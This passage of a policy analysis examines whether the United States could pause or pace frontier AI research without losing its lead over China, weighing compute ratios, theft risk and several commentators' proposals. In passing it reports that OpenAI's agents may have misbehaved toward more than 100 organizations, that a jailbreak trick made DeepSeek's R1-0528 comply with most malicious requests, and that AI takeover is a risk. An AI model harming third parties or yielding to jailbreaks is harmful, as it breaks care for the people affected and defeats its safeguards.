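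American companies could still catch up if they could use the leading Chinese models for their own research, because the difference in capability would then hardly matter and they would get the full benefit of their larger supply of chips. This is possible today because Moonshot publishes its weights, but a Chinese company or the government in Beijing might well end the practice once the published models were the best in the world. More chips would also help. If American compute rose to 5.8 times the Chinese company's during the pause, the Americans would do research 2.4 times as fast at equal capability. The largest deficit they could recover from would then rise from 28 points to 38, if research speed doubles every 30 points. They could therefore make up the 33-point deficit, though at first they would be only about 12 percent faster than the Chinese.

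## Whether the United States can afford to spend its lead

At China's recent speeds, the United States would still be two and a half to six months ahead after a six-month pause, and level or slightly behind after a year-long pause. People who agree that the lead is a matter of months draw opposite conclusions. Some want to protect every month, others would give up part of the lead for safety, and the AI Futures Project thinks that even the whole lead would provide too little time.

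### A lead too short to risk

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Leavy (2026) wrote that a country can win at AI either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by being the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Leavy argued that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. The plan calls for inspectors, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

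Leavy also thinks China already leads in open-weight models, and notes that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. If China does lead, the United States has no lead in open-weight models to lose in a pause. Amodei's rules could still make it harder for American companies to catch up, though probably not if the rules covered only frontier models and let companies publish weaker ones.

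In November, Croucher (2026) concluded in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that "it's time for America to accelerate", citing in part the investigation of Megaspeed, a company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. But training models faster does nothing to keep chips out of China, so the Megaspeed case is a better argument for enforcing export controls than for speed.

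Anthropic made a fuller case for a long lead in its May 2026 policy paper, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match their 2028 capabilities until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster than the United States does, and Huawei and Alibaba data centers sell cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world. Anthropic thinks the outcome will depend largely on policy. It wants the government to close the loopholes in chip controls, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI.

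Anthropic argues that the lead matters because powerful AI could free authoritarian governments from their reliance on people to carry out surveillance and repression. Armed forces could also use it to deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, it adds, the Chinese government would have been the first to have a system that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks.

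A close race could also make AI less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models sooner and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would profit from restrictions on them, but CAISI's figures don't depend on Anthropic's judgment.

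Anthropic describes the target of 12 to 24 months as the time China would need to reach the same capabilities, which makes it a forward-looking lead. The comparable figure today is the 8.5 to 12 months China would need to match Claude Fable 5.2, not the six to nine months by which released Chinese models trail. By that measure, the United States is already close to the lower end of the target.

A six-month pause starting in December 2026 would reduce the lead to about four months. If American research then ran 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead would return to 12 months by early 2028. At 1.3 times, that would take until the summer of 2029. Anthropic's goal is therefore compatible with a six-month pause only if the American speed advantage is large.

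### Slowing down without stopping

In May, Anthropic treated the acceleration of AI research as a reason to secure the American lead quickly, but by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw it as a reason to slow down. The two positions can be reconciled. Anthropic had already argued that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules, and none of the measures it recommended requires American companies to train models as fast as they can. Amodei expects a coordinated slowdown to leave the American lead intact, and he wants to keep the export controls that help preserve it.

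In November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The essay gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third.

The danger of authoritarian states developing powerful AI first counts against a pause long enough for China to overtake, but much less against one of three months. The lost benefits matter too, and Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But pacing also delays cures, though by less. The belief that companies can build AI safely doesn't determine how fast they should build it. These reasons count more against an open-ended halt than against a short pause with a fixed end. The claim that a pause is "infeasible" may be the stronger part of the objection,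 given that the Trump administration has rejected even pacing.

### Research at twice China's level

Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether the United States can do it without endangering its national security. Parrack concludes that it can, because the more durable American advantage is in compute. Companies would limit the compute they use for research but continue to deploy AI. Lennart Heim had made a similar argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), that a large total supply of compute lets the United States use AI widely, try more approaches and support several leading companies at once.

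In Parrack's example, the United States uses twice as much compute as China for research and the rest of its compute for safety and security. Under the square-root rule, twice the compute makes research about 1.4 times as fast when the models are equally capable, so the American lead would keep growing.

By the same rule, such a cap would gain little time. Going from the usual 1.9 times China's speed to 1.4 times would slow a leading American company by only a quarter, so it would have to keep to the cap for about four years to delay a given capability by one year. A cap at China's own speed would slow the company by almost half and produce a year's delay in a little over two years, while the lead stayed the same. The United States could therefore get Amodei's "extra year or two" without giving up any of its lead, but only if pacing starts years before the dangerous capabilities would arrive.

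Even this may be too favorable. If the United States is advancing only 1.3 times as fast as China, the ratio seen on Epoch's index, slowing down by a quarter would stop its lead from growing, even with twice China's research compute.

Parrack also doubts that racing is as fast as it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations that its agents may have misbehaved toward them. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. But OpenAI's rivals kept working during the delays, so the American frontier was delayed less than OpenAI was.

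The rest of the argument concerns the compute that research doesn't use. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute, and China has one and uses half of it for research. If one American company matched that research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, and China would have half a unit. Parrack therefore gets a 17-to-1 American advantage in deployed AI. If four American companies each matched China's research, the advantage would still be 14 to 1.

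Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its compute while the United States can't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack answers the first by arguing that each American laboratory could match China's research by itself. This would cost more than Parrack suggests, but Google, at least, could afford it.

If export controls failed, the damage would be greater, because the plan depends on the compute ratio. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2025 that changes to the controls could move the American advantage anywhere between 30 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, as summarized in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. If the ratio of total compute fell to 1.7 to 1 and China used half of its compute for research, the United States would need almost 60% of its own to do twice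 as much research as China, leaving it an advantage of only 1.4 to 1 in deployed AI. Pacing on Parrack's terms therefore requires strong controls for as long as the pacing lasts.

If the United States did lose its research lead, Parrack would have it rely on its larger number of AI workers. With models of roughly equal quality, the United States could run nine times as many AI workers as China and put several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. This works only while the models are nearly equal. Kimi K3 produced no full attacks in the ExploitBench hacking test, and nine copies of it would probably not have done much better. A country with more but weaker AI could likewise gain little from its larger numbers.

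### Cheaper and more conditional forms of restraint

Strange Loop Canon reports that Alexander also estimated that safety rules would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training. If a company had to cut its research compute by 2% to pay for them, its research would slow by about 1% under the square-root rule, or less than four days a year. This is a good reply to the claim that mandatory testing would lose the race, but it doesn't apply to a pause, which delays research directly, however little it adds to the budget.

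Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff out of that research, for example into spreading existing AI through the economy. This would use up none of the lead until the danger appeared. But the acceleration that makes the research dangerous also increases the progress lost in each month of delay, so the rule would take effect when slowing down sets companies back the most.

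In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), Hal Brands agrees that the United States can slow down and stay ahead, provided that it couples any pause or pacing with a serious effort to make China show similar restraint. Parrack's plan is meant to work even if China shows no restraint. Brands's condition is harder to meet, but it would allow a much longer slowdown, because the US lead would no longer limit how long it could last.

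### If safety takes many years

The AI Futures Project compares the American lead with the time needed to make AI safe. Lifland writes that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead. If so, the lead is too short however the United States uses it, and the country probably needs an agreement with China. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their own proposal, a compute cap, is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to put something more lasting in place.

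Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. They would then move as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down as well.

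Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about what a year or two of safety research can achieve. Amodei argues that it could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers plenty to study. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. Both could be right, since the risk could fall greatly and still be far from very small. Neither has measured how quickly the research lowers the risk, and that rate matters more to the choice between their plans than adding a month or two to the estimated lead.

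Pausing before an agreement could weaken the American position in the talks. Anthropic argued in May that engagement with China works best when the United States is far ahead. A pause would reduce that lead every month the talks continued, and Beijing could take its time. To resume development with at least three months of lead, the United States would have to end the talks after five and a half to nine months.

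On the other hand, a large American lead may prevent an agreement. Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. A pause with a published end date would give China some of the equality it wants and limit how much it could gain by stalling. American companies would still have most of the chips, so a threat to resume would be credible.

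If the talks failed, Lifland's plan would become much like Parrack's. Going as slowly as possible without losing means doing research at about China's speed. An American company could do that with less than a third of its usual research compute if American and Chinese models were equally capable, but the longer the talks had lasted, the less likely it is that the models would still be equally capable.

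### A lead that can be stolen

All of these plans assume that American companies can keep what they have built to themselves. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much or all of it overnight by stealing models' weights (their trained parameters), copying research secrets or distilling models. Stealing the weights gives the thief the model itself, while distillation produces only an imperfect copy.

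Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that frontier laboratories are far from ready for an attack by a state. In July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employees' accounts. The break-in doesn't show that outsiders could have copied a frontier model's weights, or that China has done so, but a state can spend far more time and money on an attack than a startup can.

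A theft would harm the lead more during a pause than during a race. At the middle estimate of China's speed, a six-month pause without a theft would end with the United States about four months ahead. If China stole the best American model on the first day and kept improving it at that speed, the pause would end with China six months ahead. If American companies kept working after the same theft, 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese ones, they would be more than five months ahead again after six months, provided there was no second theft.

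Harjas nevertheless concludes that it makes no sense for the United States to let its laboratories push the frontier before they are secure. The most damaging theft would be of an AI that does research better than people, because it would speed up Chinese research just when a lead mattered most and leave American companies no lead to use for safety work. Parrack also wants to use pacing to improve security, but this only works if companies do the security work, and the first weeks of a pause would be the most dangerous. The American lead in chips is safer from theft, since nobody can copy a data center over a network.

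Theft also weakens the case for speeding up. If China can copy each new model soon after an American company finishes it, going faster mostly gives China better models.

### How months of lead become power

Even a secure lead brings little benefit until people use the better models. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and security services. If China got a capability ten months after the United States, but its factories took a year less than American ones to start using it, they would be using it two months earlier.

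Chinese companies appear to be working toward this. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, describes a strategy of offering models cheap and good enough for mass adoption, which reduces the profit margins on premium American AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also says that a shortage of resources and Beijing's priorities are pushing Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, thinks Americans have to settle their fears of AI if they want to pull ahead.

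A pause on new models wouldn't stop adoption. It might even speed adoption up, if companies moved compute from research to serving customers and businesses had time to learn what existing models can do. If adoption matters most, giving up a few months of lead in models would do less harm than it appears.

Cybersecurity is the clearest exception, because attackers and defenders can use a new model almost at once. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Only friendly companies had the model for those few months, and that was long enough to make a widely used browser harder to attack. If China had built the model first, its hackers could have used the same months to exploit the bugs.

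Critics of the race doubt that such advantages add up to dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the zero-sum view that whoever first reaches human-level general AI wins. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should suddenly matter so little. He also wonders how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Anthropic itself expects a continuing contest with no finish line, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins".

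Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that being slightly ahead in most technologies isn't decisive. One exception was a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead could mean a huge difference in capability. Alexander doubted this would happen, because compute often limits progress. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic makes the exception more relevant than it was then, though research that only doubles in speed is still far from a fast takeoff.

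Bauschard poses a dilemma for those who refuse to give up any lead. If AI won't be powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances, a few months hardly matter. If it will be, there is little reason to assume the United States could control it, and building it first could be a disaster for the winner. The case for protecting every month of the lead is strongest between these extremes, where AI is powerful enough to give one country a decisive advantage but still does what that country's government wants.
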